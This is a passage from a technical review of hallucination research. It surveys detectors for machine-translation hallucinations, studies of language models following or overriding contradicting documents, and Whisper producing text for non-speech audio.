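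Ferrando and colleagues made a German-to-English model hallucinate by inserting an unknown-word token into its prefix, and found that the source then had little influence on the output. They also found that, in the smallest version of M2M-100, the source's share of the influence was much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. This matches the higher hallucination rate when translating from English.

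In both of these studies, the researchers disturbed the prefix themselves. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested the measure on naturally occurring hallucinations, using German–English translations that Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had collected. A low source share was a very good warning sign of fully detached hallucinations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of them, 67% of the flagged translations were real cases, compared with 31% when using the model's own low confidence. But for hallucinations of all kinds, the figures were 12.5% and 13.9%, so source share no longer did better. ALTI+ averages the source share over all the words of a translation, so words that follow the source can mask those that do not.

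For *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues applied the same idea in reverse, computing how much each source token contributed to the whole translation. Many unused source tokens suggest that the translation has left something out.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, found evidence against the hypothesis that hallucinations have a low source share. They altered English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising words or inserting a token, and collected about 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation became a hallucination. Measured by relevance propagation, the source share was about 0.1 higher for these hallucinations than for the original translations.

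In a good translation, the influential source tokens change from one output word to the next, but in the hallucinations a few tokens, mostly near the beginning of the source, stayed influential throughout. Xu and colleagues measured this "staticity" as the similarity between the patterns of influence at neighbouring steps. They used it and a few related features to build a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters, which did well on natural hallucinations but much worse without staticity.

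These findings can be at least partly reconciled. A strange prefix increases the prefix's share of influence, but a damaged source does not necessarily do so. A model could also be influenced mostly by the single source word "Stockholm" and still write about a hotel. The source's total share of influence could then be the same as in normal translation, but the failure can be detected by checking whether the influence ever moves on to the next source word.

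### Detectors that need no reference translation

The simplest detector uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in the output:

(1/L) Σ log p(y_k | c, x, y_1 … y_(k−1)), summed over k = 1 to L

where L is the number of tokens. Dividing by L keeps long sentences from looking uncertain merely because they have more tokens. A value of −0.36 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.7.

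A second detector translates the sentence ten more times, each time with random parts of the network switched off (dropout), and measures how much these translations differ from the original one.

Several other detectors use attention, the weights with which the decoder combines information from the source tokens. Researchers had noticed that in some hallucinations nearly all the attention went to the token marking the end of the source sentence, which carries little content. One detector therefore measures the share of attention on that token. Another counts the source words that receive almost no attention.

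In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) average the attention over all output words to get one distribution over the source tokens, then compute how much attention would have to move to turn it into a reference distribution. The first reference is uniform attention. If all the attention falls on one word of a four-word source, three quarters of it has to move. The second reference is a collection of distributions from good translations. This comparison also takes into account how far along the sentence the attention has to move, and its score is the average distance to the four nearest examples of similar length. A combined detector uses the uniform comparison for extreme cases and the collection for the rest.

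Other detectors use a separate model. LaBSE converts sentences in many languages into vectors and places translations close together, so a large distance between source and output suggests that the translation is unfaithful. COMET-QE predicts the quality score a human would give the translation. Token-level detectors are trained to label each word as supported by the source or not, usually on correct translations in which a program has replaced some words.

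### The German–English test

Most early detectors had been validated only on artificial errors. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins wanted to know whether these detectors would also find rare, natural hallucinations. They kept a third of their 5.8 million sentence pairs out of training, which left about 1.3 million sentences to search after they filtered out mismatched pairs.

They then used each detector to choose translations for professional translators to label. They took the 250 it ranked most suspicious and another 250 at random from its lowest-scoring 0.4%, or about 5,000 sentences. Of the resulting 3,415 translations, 294 were hallucinations, 1,073 had lesser errors, and 2,048 (60%) were correct.

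Sequence log-probability did best among the methods that need no reference translation. It matched COMET, a quality measure that compares the output with a correct translation. COMET-QE, the version of COMET that needs no reference, was among the worst. Most of the translations it flagged contained errors, but it scored hallucinations no worse than milder mistakes and missed almost all the fully detached ones. This is probably because its training data contained few terrible translations. Using it to confirm what log-probability flagged would have discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had caught.

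Methods developed in artificial settings also performed poorly. Earlier work had treated a translation as a hallucination if its chrF2 score, which measures how much its character sequences overlap with the reference, was below 1%. This rule flagged 2 of the 1.3 million translations. A search for sentences that the model had produced for several different sources flagged 47 of the labelled translations, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct. The trained token-level detector mostly flagged correct translations.

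Attention on the end-of-sentence token was also useless for detection, since almost every translation it flagged was correct. Ferrando and colleagues found that when attention to this token was high, more of the information in the decoder came from the prefix, which helps explain why. The model seems to use the token to skip the source for a moment, which is sensible when finishing a word or adding a particle. However, the token's measured contribution differs between methods. It contributed more than any other source token in the relevance analysis of Voita and colleagues, but almost nothing in the attention analysis of Ferrando and colleagues.

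Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues later ran the optimal-transport detector on the same labelled translations. The table gives the chance, in percent, that each detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that isn't a hallucination. Random guessing would score 50. CometKiwi is a newer quality model of the same type as COMET-QE, and its training data included some hallucinations.

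| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 | 83.4 |
| Source words without attention | 95.8 | 77.4 | 59.5 | 79.4 |
| Optimal transport, combined | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| CometKiwi | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 | 87.0 |
| LaBSE | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 | 91.7 |

These percentages make the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. To catch 90% of the hallucinations, log-probability also has to flag 59% of the other translations, optimal transport 48% and LaBSE 27%. The other translations in this set are unusually difficult, since detectors had picked out most of them as suspicious, so the false alarm rate on ordinary text should be lower. But hallucinations are also much rarer in ordinary text than in this set, where they make up 9% of the translations.

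A second problem is that the selection excluded any hallucination that no detector flagged. A fluent, confident one could enter the set only if a different method flagged it. The test therefore ranks the detectors but cannot show how many hallucinations they all miss.

### Repairing flagged translations

A warning is more useful if the system can act on it. In the repair that raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85%, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used log-probability to flag the outputs and COMET-QE to choose among the dropout alternatives. COMET-QE worked here even though it had failed as a detector. Most of the alternatives were reasonable, and choosing the best of several translations of one sentence is easier than recognising a terrible one among translations of thousands of unrelated sentences.

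The 85% applies to a fairly mild sample. Dale and colleagues used the same method on 200 harder cases, of which 55% were initially hallucinations and 20% were correct. Choosing among alternatives with COMET-QE raised the share of correct translations to 54%, compared with 56% for LaBSE and 49% for the source share from ALTI+. Hallucinations fell to about 22% with COMET-QE and 16% with LaBSE. Dropout produced better alternatives than ordinary sampling or beam searches designed for variety, and quality was still improving at ten alternatives.

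### When a model is confidently wrong

Low confidence can reveal an output that follows the prior, even though the prior favours familiar phrases, because the probability is divided among many such phrases. If the model can extract little from a source except that it concerns travel, it might write about the hotel, the staff, the rooms or the breakfast, and none of these is very probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-token stock sentence contains four such choices at probability 0.1 and six predictable tokens at 0.8. Its average log-probability is −1.05, while a faithful translation with ten tokens at 0.7 scores −0.36. Dropout samples vary for the same reason, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that hallucinations were less stable than other translations.

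The argument fails when the prior favours a single answer. In the World Cup example, suppose the model's memory gives odds of 99 to 1 for "two" over "three", and the document produces the same shift of 2.55 towards "three". "Two" remains ahead by nearly 8 to 1, with a probability of about 0.89 and a log-probability of −0.12. By this measure, the wrong answer looks safer than the faithful translation. Log-probability reflects how concentrated the contextual distribution is, and a strong memory concentrates it as well as a clear document does.

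Translation offers some support for this. Xu and colleagues tested the model's probability as a detector of natural hallucinations in translations from legal German and from English talks. It scored 37.7 and 49.8, respectively, on the scale used in the table. The first figure means that a hallucination usually had a *higher* probability than another translation. They observed that the model could give a faithful output with rare words a lower probability than a hallucination made of common words. Repetition probably contributed too. A simple check for repeated phrases caught 59% of the hallucinations from German and 71% from English, and once a model starts to loop, each repetition makes the next more likely. This looping would also explain the weak result for oscillatory hallucinations in the table.

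A language model that answers from a document is more exposed to the problem, because its memory often holds one specific answer. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, propose a detector that does not use confidence. For each attention head (one of the many units that compute attention in parallel), they calculate

lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

where A(context) is the average attention on a token of the context and A(new) is the average on a token that the model has just written. A linear classifier combines the ratios from all the heads. It worked about as well as a classifier with access to all of the network's hidden states, and one trained on a model with 7 billion parameters also worked on a model with 13 billion.

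This is a better use of attention than a fixed rule about one token, because the classifier can learn which heads matter, including those that copy from the context. Attention still measures where the model takes information from, not how much that information changes the answer. A model could attend closely to the three winning years and still answer "two" because the resulting shift is too small. In translation, when Xu and colleagues computed their features from attention weights instead of relevance, the scores fell from 91.4 and 96.5 to 70.1 and 68.6. However, they averaged the heads, which removed the differences between heads that Lookback Lens uses.

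A more direct measure runs the model a second time without the context and compares the probability of each token:

d_k = log p(y_k | c, x, y_1 … y_(k−1)) − log p(y_k | x, y_1 … y_(k−1))

In the original World Cup example, the document lowers the probability of "two" from 0.80 to 0.50, so d is −0.47. The model still answers "two", even though the document made that answer less likely. The answer's log-probability alone does not show this drop.

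This measure can also miss conflicts between the source and the prior. With the 99-to-1 memory, d for "two" is only −0.11, because a probability near 1 barely changes. The conflict is much clearer for the rejected answer, "three", where d is +2.4, so a detector should examine the alternatives as well as the chosen token. The difference is also close to zero for words that the prefix already determines, whether the sentence is faithful or not. Voita and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier method that compared a translation model's predictions with those of a second decoder that could not see the source. If the two predictions agree, the main model may still have used the source, because the source and the prior may favour the same word.

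### Language-model translations and scarce languages

Detectors designed for older systems work poorly on language models because the typical errors have changed. Vasileva and Sim found that LaBSE could not reliably catch additions such as the Dutch "North Korea", since one extra phrase barely changes the meaning of the whole sentence. They then tested their company's quality model, which they trained further on artificial additions in 13 language pairs, and their check for unmatched words, which flags two or more consecutive output words that align with nothing in the source.

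Both did well on 4,901 translations by recent systems, of which 54 contained additions, mostly refusals or commentary. The quality model found 80% of these and the alignment check found all of them, with few false alarms. The quality model found only 18% of the small, fluent additions in Italian, though it raised no false alarms there. The alignment check found far more, but it also raised the many false alarms already described. The five additions it missed were each one word long, and lowering the limit to one word would have produced even more false alarms.

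General language models can also serve as detectors. Vasileva and Sim cite a 2024 study by Benkirane and colleagues that tested this on *HalOmi*. The language models outperformed a specialised quality model for widely used languages and roughly matched it for languages with little data.

Sinhala, which *HalOmi* does not cover, had no labelled examples. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke created 45,000 from correct translations by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites and paraphrasing at random. They trained a token-level detector on part of this set. It scored 97 on the table's scale, compared with 88 for both log-probability and LaBSE. In the best weighted combination of the three, log-probability had a weight of zero.

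Such a detector might learn only to recognise tampered English. To check this, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke paired the translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences, and the detector's score fell to 54, close to guessing. It also flagged every correct English sentence paired with an unrelated source, but only 4.5% of those paired with their own source. However, a detector trained without any Sinhala still scored 85, so the artificial errors leave traces in the English that real hallucinations may lack.

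They then ran the detector on the output of eight real translation systems, and it flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 sentences per system. In the weakest systems, flagged words tended to be ones the system had low confidence in (a rank correlation of −0.44 in one case). In the strongest, this link nearly disappeared (−0.10), and they conclude that strong systems' remaining errors are largely confident ones. That would make sense if better training removes the uncertain hallucinations first. But nobody has checked the flagged sentences by hand, and the detector also flags harmless paraphrases, which a model can write with full confidence. If most of a strong system's few flagged sentences are paraphrases, that alone would make the correlation weak.

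## Answers that contradict the supplied document

A model can answer a factual question without a document, so researchers can observe separately what its prior produces and what a document changes. In the basic experiment, they ask a question on its own and record the model's answer. They then ask again with a document that gives a different answer, and count how often the model repeats its original answer, adopts the document's, or gives a third answer.

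How often models contradict the supplied document depends heavily on how researchers write it. One way of writing it led to the conclusion that models persist in answering from memory, and another to the conclusion that they follow almost any text they are given.

### Passages with swapped names

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a program to find the person, place, date, number or organisation that answered a question and replace every mention of it in an existing passage with another answer, usually of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Later researchers use the altered questions from the Natural Questions collection as a test set called NQ-Swap.

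The model was T5, an encoder-decoder from Google, which Longpre and colleagues trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated the memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s the share that give the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, M is 20/70, or 0.29. M excludes the 30 other replies, so a model confused by the swap can have a low M without following the document.

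T5 often made this mistake. After training on Natural Questions, it rarely gave the substitute answer to more than half the questions, and it gave the original answer to as many as 20%. After training on questions about news stories, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The ratio of original to substitute answers was highest on questions from the training data and rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

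Low confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. When T5 repeated the original answer despite an altered Natural Questions passage, it was less confident than with the unaltered passage in only 62–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

T5's training probably contributed to its reliance on memory. It learned from one automatically retrieved passage per question, which did not always contain the answer, so answering from memory sometimes helped. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) studied a system that learned to read many passages together. Its memorization ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a trivia collection. The system relied more on memory when its retrieved passages contained the answer less often.

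### Fluent counter-evidence

Swapping a name in a passage can make the passage incoherent. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The word "London" shifts the log-odds towards London, but the monument and the country shift them back, so the total context shift Δ is small. Some answers that this test counts as prior override are therefore responses to evidence that the swap left in the passage.

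Xie and colleagues had a language model write the contradicting passage from scratch instead. They first asked the model under test for an answer with supporting background, for example that Demis Hassabis is the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. They then chose a rival answer, in this case Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT invent evidence for it. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its memory of that fact was not firm. The resulting data set is called ConflictQA.

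They tried both designs on eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models mostly kept their own answers when the passage had swapped names and mostly adopted the passage's answer when it was fluent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives a compliance rate of about 96% for the fluent passages. Since the same models behaved both ways, the opposite conclusions came at least partly from differences in the documents, not just from newer models.

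Xie and colleagues found that models tended to keep their own answers when given both a passage that supported those answers and one that contradicted them. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but two equally convincing passages would cancel out, and a coherent reasoner would fall back on its prior too. A model would show a bias only if it favoured its own answer by more than its prior odds justify.

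### How far the document departs from the truth

Longpre and Xie mainly studied whether models follow a document that contradicts what they learned, so a model that always followed the document would score perfectly. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also tested whether models could choose the right source. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer, and then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and gave names slight, significant and comical changes, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

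One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but without a document, the model answered 20 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the document's figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Across the six models, a model was less likely to adopt the document's answer when that answer was further from the truth, and when the model was more confident in its own. For every 10 percentage points of probability a model added to its own answer, it became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's, depending on the subject.

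Both results fit the equation for the context shift, because an implausible claim and a confident memory each lower the prior odds of the document's answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a document produces a shift of 5, which multiplies the odds of its answer by about 148. If the document gives 45 mg and the model's prior favours 20 mg by 30 to 1, the final odds favour 45 mg by about 5 to 1. If the document gives 300 mg and the prior favours 20 mg by 1,200 to 1, the final odds still favour 20 mg by about 8 to 1.

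Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a false document's answer much more often than they let their prior override a correct document. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, the six models kept their own wrong answers 4–7% of the time. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates, like those of Longpre and Xie, describe older models.

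Wu and colleagues also tested a correction method based on the model's confidence. The method generates one answer with the document and one without, ranks each by average token probability among answers generated the same way, and keeps the one that ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. But the share of all test cases in which it gave a wrong answer from memory when the document was correct also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%, and for Llama 3 from 2.1% to 18.8%.

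### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

The memorization ratio misses any context shift too small to change the final answer, as in the invented World Cup example. Du and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on context and prior knowledge, propose two scores that use the whole distribution. The persuasion score of a context c for a query x is

ψ(c, x) = Σ p(y | c, x) · log [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)], summed over all answers y

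This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The susceptibility score of the query is the average persuasion score of the contexts that might accompany it:

χ(x) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, x), summed over all contexts c

χ equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. It is zero if no context changes the answer distribution.

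In the World Cup example, the probability of "two" falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and that of "three" rises from 0.05 to 0.40. If the combined probability of all other answers falls from 0.15 to 0.10, the persuasion score is 0.56 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A document that confirmed "two" and raised its probability from 0.80 to 1 would score 0.22 nats. The score therefore shows that the probabilities changed, but not in which direction.

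Nguyen and colleagues use a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves a model's answers towards a chosen target. The score is based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. If any two different answers are one unit apart, the distance between the model's answers and a distribution with all its probability on "three" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 in the example.

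Du and colleagues found that for open questions, susceptibility mostly fell as the memorization ratio rose, as one would expect. The exception was the group with the lowest ratios, which includes questions the model may never have known the answer to. For yes-or-no questions, however, susceptibility mostly rose with the ratio.

### Newer models and a single document

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, using 9,970 calls. The contradicting document was one confident sentence, such as a false statement of who directed a film. In one condition, the model read this sentence and then the question. In another, it had already answered the question in the same conversation before it saw the sentence. A third condition used only 100 of the questions. Its prompt included the sentence but also an instruction to the model to use its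 own knowledge.

The table gives the percentage of replies that adopted the document's answer. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects have the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "well-known" questions are the third whose subjects have the most.

| Model | Document alone: obscure | Document alone: well-known | After its own answer: obscure | After its own answer: well-known | Told to use its own knowledge |
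|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When given a single document, four of the five models almost always repeated its answer, even about well-known subjects. A statement followed by a question resembles a reading exercise, in which repeating the statement is a reasonable reply, so this does not mean that the models' own knowledge was missing or uncertain. When told to use their own knowledge, the three closed models rarely gave the document's answer.

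The last column makes the closed models look more reliable than they were because it leaves out replies that matched neither answer. The separate figures for obscure and well-known subjects imply that such replies made up about a third of Claude's total and half of Gemini's. DeepSeek also gave neither answer in about a quarter of the conversations in which it had already answered, so its low rates in those conversations partly reflect hedging.

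A model is more likely to keep to an answer it has already given in the conversation, much as the words "Do not drive" lead a translation model to complete a stock phrase. For some models, the effect was weaker when a single message merely reported their earlier answer. GPT-5.5 adopted the document's answer 98% of the time in that version, compared with 84% when its earlier answer appeared as its own turn.

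The study has other limits. The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so the document often contradicted a guess rather than a known fact. One-sentence documents about creative works are also very unlike what a search system retrieves. Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between Longpre and Xie to the coherence of their passages, but he did not compare coherent and incoherent passages himself.

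### What the task requires

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used the same conflicts in several tasks. They took questions with more than one defensible answer and found which answer each model consistently preferred. They then supplied passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, a plausible contradiction attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

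When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, a conflict between the passage and the model's prior knowledge made little difference. When the task was to draw an answer from the passage, often by paraphrase or inference, every model did worse if there was a conflict. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 percentage points on implausible passages, the largest drop among the six models, even though its prompt included an instruction to rely only on the passage.

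In Jeripity Venkata's test, by contrast, all five models followed a false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document. The difference is probably due to the tasks. The models could copy the answer from a single sentence, much as in the copying task where Sun and colleagues also found little effect. Prior override seems more likely when a model has to do more with a passage than repeat it.

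Plausibility mattered most when the task called for memory. GPT-5.2 gave its preferred answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% after an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% after a plausible one. GPT-5.5 resisted contradiction much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, but the prompt in that test warned that the document might contain errors. The questions also had settled answers, and a well-argued passage is a better reason to change an answer when the question is contested.

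Sun and colleagues also tried adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model. This helped when the answer should come from the passage and hurt when it should come from memory. Repeating the passage until it was equally long helped about as much or more, and did less harm on memory questions. Repetition adds no new evidence, so it would not change a coherent reasoner's answer.

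Prior override can also distort measurements, because researchers often use language models to grade answers. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. A model answered that toothache is treatable at home and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o, acting as grader, was supposed to check the reply against the reference answer, "Yes", but marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 between two humans.

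### Who makes the claim, and how

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models the same kinds of claims, attributed to either a user or a document. The newest models were GPT-4o and the Qwen3 family. They estimated that, for GPT-4o on common-sense questions, already knowing the answer multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 70, a correct claim from a document by 10.5, and a correct claim from a user by 7.9.

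Models followed the document more than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, and this preference was generally stronger after instruction tuning. But most models were poor at telling helpful claims from harmful ones. Averaged over the models, they accepted a correct claim in 78–90% of cases where they had been wrong, but kept a correct answer against a false claim in only 31–41%. Most models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, which may have made them more compliant.

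The wording of a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. They asked two yes-or-no questions about each claim, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is, and counted a model as persuaded only if it answered both falsely. They analysed the 16 models that already knew enough of the facts.

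Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and a tone suited to small children were unusually persuasive. Hesitant claims, questions and claims attributed to someone's brother were unusually weak. Some of these differences are sensible, since "might be" expresses less certainty than a plain statement and an authority is often a more reliable source than a relative. The effect of talking to the model like a child is harder to defend, because the tone adds no evidence.

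### Facts that change

A model has good reason to trust a document over its memory when the fact may have changed since training. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, tested whether models reason this way. They collected 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as the baseball player Juan Soto's team, and a similar number of stable facts, such as birthplaces. A model that reasoned this way would accept a document about Soto's new team but reject one that gave him a different birthplace.

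Most models accepted both false documents about stable facts and true documents about changed facts. Qwen3-8B gave the false answer 87% of the time in the first case and the new answer 81% of the time in the second. The larger GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the false answer less often (58%) but also gave the new answer less often (64%).

In 19% of cases where the document gave a true update, GPT-OSS-120B repeated the answer it had given without a document. Its prior overrode the document somewhat less often than that, since a few of those answers were already up to date.

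Wallat and colleagues then examined what the models wrote while reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B identified a stable fact as stable in 79% of the cases they analysed, but used this to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. For changed facts, it identified the fact as changeable in 91% of cases and used this in 63%. Qwen3-8B usually failed earlier because it seldom detected that the document contradicted its memory.

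Asking models to consider whether the fact might change helped with real updates, raising GPT-OSS-120B's share of correct answers from 64% to 75%. It barely changed how often GPT-OSS-120B accepted false documents about stable facts, so the models used the possibility of change mainly as a reason to accept a document and hardly ever to reject one.

### Errors that do not come from the prior

A model can answer a question about a document incorrectly for reasons other than memory. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports a test by the AI company Seekr with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. With only the correct statement in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 95.0% correctly and Qwen2.5 72B 92.5%. When Seekr added similar statements from other years, accuracy fell to 85.0% and 87.5%, drops of only eight and four questions. When the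 system had to search all the statements itself, accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 37.1% and 30.4%, mostly because the search selected the wrong statement.

The models are unlikely to have memorised the figures for each year, so they probably copied a number from a neighbouring record. If a wrong answer matches the one the model gives without any documents, it probably came from memory. If it matches a figure in another retrieved record, the model has probably misread its context, and making it rely more on the context would not help.

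The causes can also combine. A 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, used real documents and found that models changed wrong answers more reliably than artificial tests suggested. But if a model's wrong answer appeared anywhere in the document, the model was more likely to keep it. In such cases, the model's memory seems to influence which part of the document it uses.

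General tests of document-based answering tend to mix these errors. *FaithEval*, a 2024 benchmark from Salesforce, includes documents that contradict common knowledge, documents that lack the answer, and sets of documents that disagree with one another. *FACTS Grounding*, from Google DeepMind, requires long answers that rely only on a supplied document. A model can score poorly on either test even if its memory never overrode a document.

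### What predicts override

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, looked for predictors of override in 31 open models. Their prompts stated a false fact, such as a wrong capital for a country, and then asked about it. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). Part of this trend arises because some small models could not say who wrote the books they were asked about, even without a conflicting document, so they had no correct memorised answer to give.

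How often a country's name appears in ordinary text predicted memorised answers in 17 of the 31 models. This frequency is a rough guide to how often the country appeared in a model's training data. It had no effect in Qwen3 32B, the largest model. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, but their word counts may also not match Qwen's training data.

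Page views remained a good predictor for the models in the table above once they had committed to an answer. According to Jeripity Venkata, each 2.7-fold increase in views lowered the odds of a model adopting the document's answer by 31–40%. How often people had edited the subject's Wikidata entry, a sign of an unsettled fact, did not improve the prediction. He notes that an earlier study found edit frequency to be the better predictor, but that study included facts that change or are disputed.

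An implausible claim makes override somewhat more likely. Some of the documents that Llama 4 rejected named an Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul, or a man who died in 1954 as a director of the TV series *Breaking Bad*. More often, Llama 4 rejected a document simply because it had learned the right answer in training.

Coherence, by contrast, makes models more likely to give the document's answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of that answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. Length alone may account for some of this. In Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, putting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the claim and the question raised compliance from 29% to 93%. In other model families, though, unrelated prose often lowered compliance, while coherent passages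 raised the probability of the document's answer in every family.

The wording of the request can outweigh all of these factors. Instructing the model to use either the document or its own knowledge changed compliance by 29 to 94 percentage points in Jeripity Venkata's models. A much smaller change in wording can matter almost as much. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false claim in the prompt the same but replaced the question after it with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. This changed the rate of memorised answers in Qwen3 14B by up to 95 points.

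## Speech and images: output that follows expectation instead of the signal

A document nearly always contains something relevant to the question, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's answer comes from memory. Audio and images allow cleaner tests. Researchers can give a speech recogniser a recording without speech, or ask a model about a picture they have removed, and any specific content in the output must come from training. They can also change only one visible detail in a picture, such as the number of legs on a dog.

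These errors can occur either because the model fails to extract the evidence from the signal, which is a failure of perception, or because it extracts the evidence but still produces the output its prior favors.

### Transcripts of silence

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has the same encoder-decoder design as the older translation systems, but its input is up to 30 seconds of audio instead of a source sentence. Its decoder continues from the words it has already written, so it is also a language model. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts that nobody had checked by hand.

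If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, animals, machines and silence. The model output words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Some hallucinations credited the subtitles to a volunteer group.

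Phrases thanking viewers are common at the end of online videos. If captions in the training data pair these phrases with music, applause or silence, the decoder learns to give them a high probability regardless of the sound. Raunak and colleagues produced the same effect in translation by pairing one target sentence with a thousand unrelated source sentences.

The particular sound seems to matter little. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to several lengths. When a changed clip produced a hallucination, the text matched the original clip's in only 18–31% of cases. Clip length mattered more. Hallucinations occurred for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips.

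Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the same version on three kinds of audio without speech.

| Audio | Clips | Output contains words | Any output, even a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room noise | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

The two right-hand columns show one reason published rates for Whisper disagree. Clip length is probably another, since most of Barański's clips came from a collection of ten-second recordings, the length with the fewest hallucinations.

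Real conversations contain silence too. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran Whisper on more than 13,000 recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example by describing violence. Inventions were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

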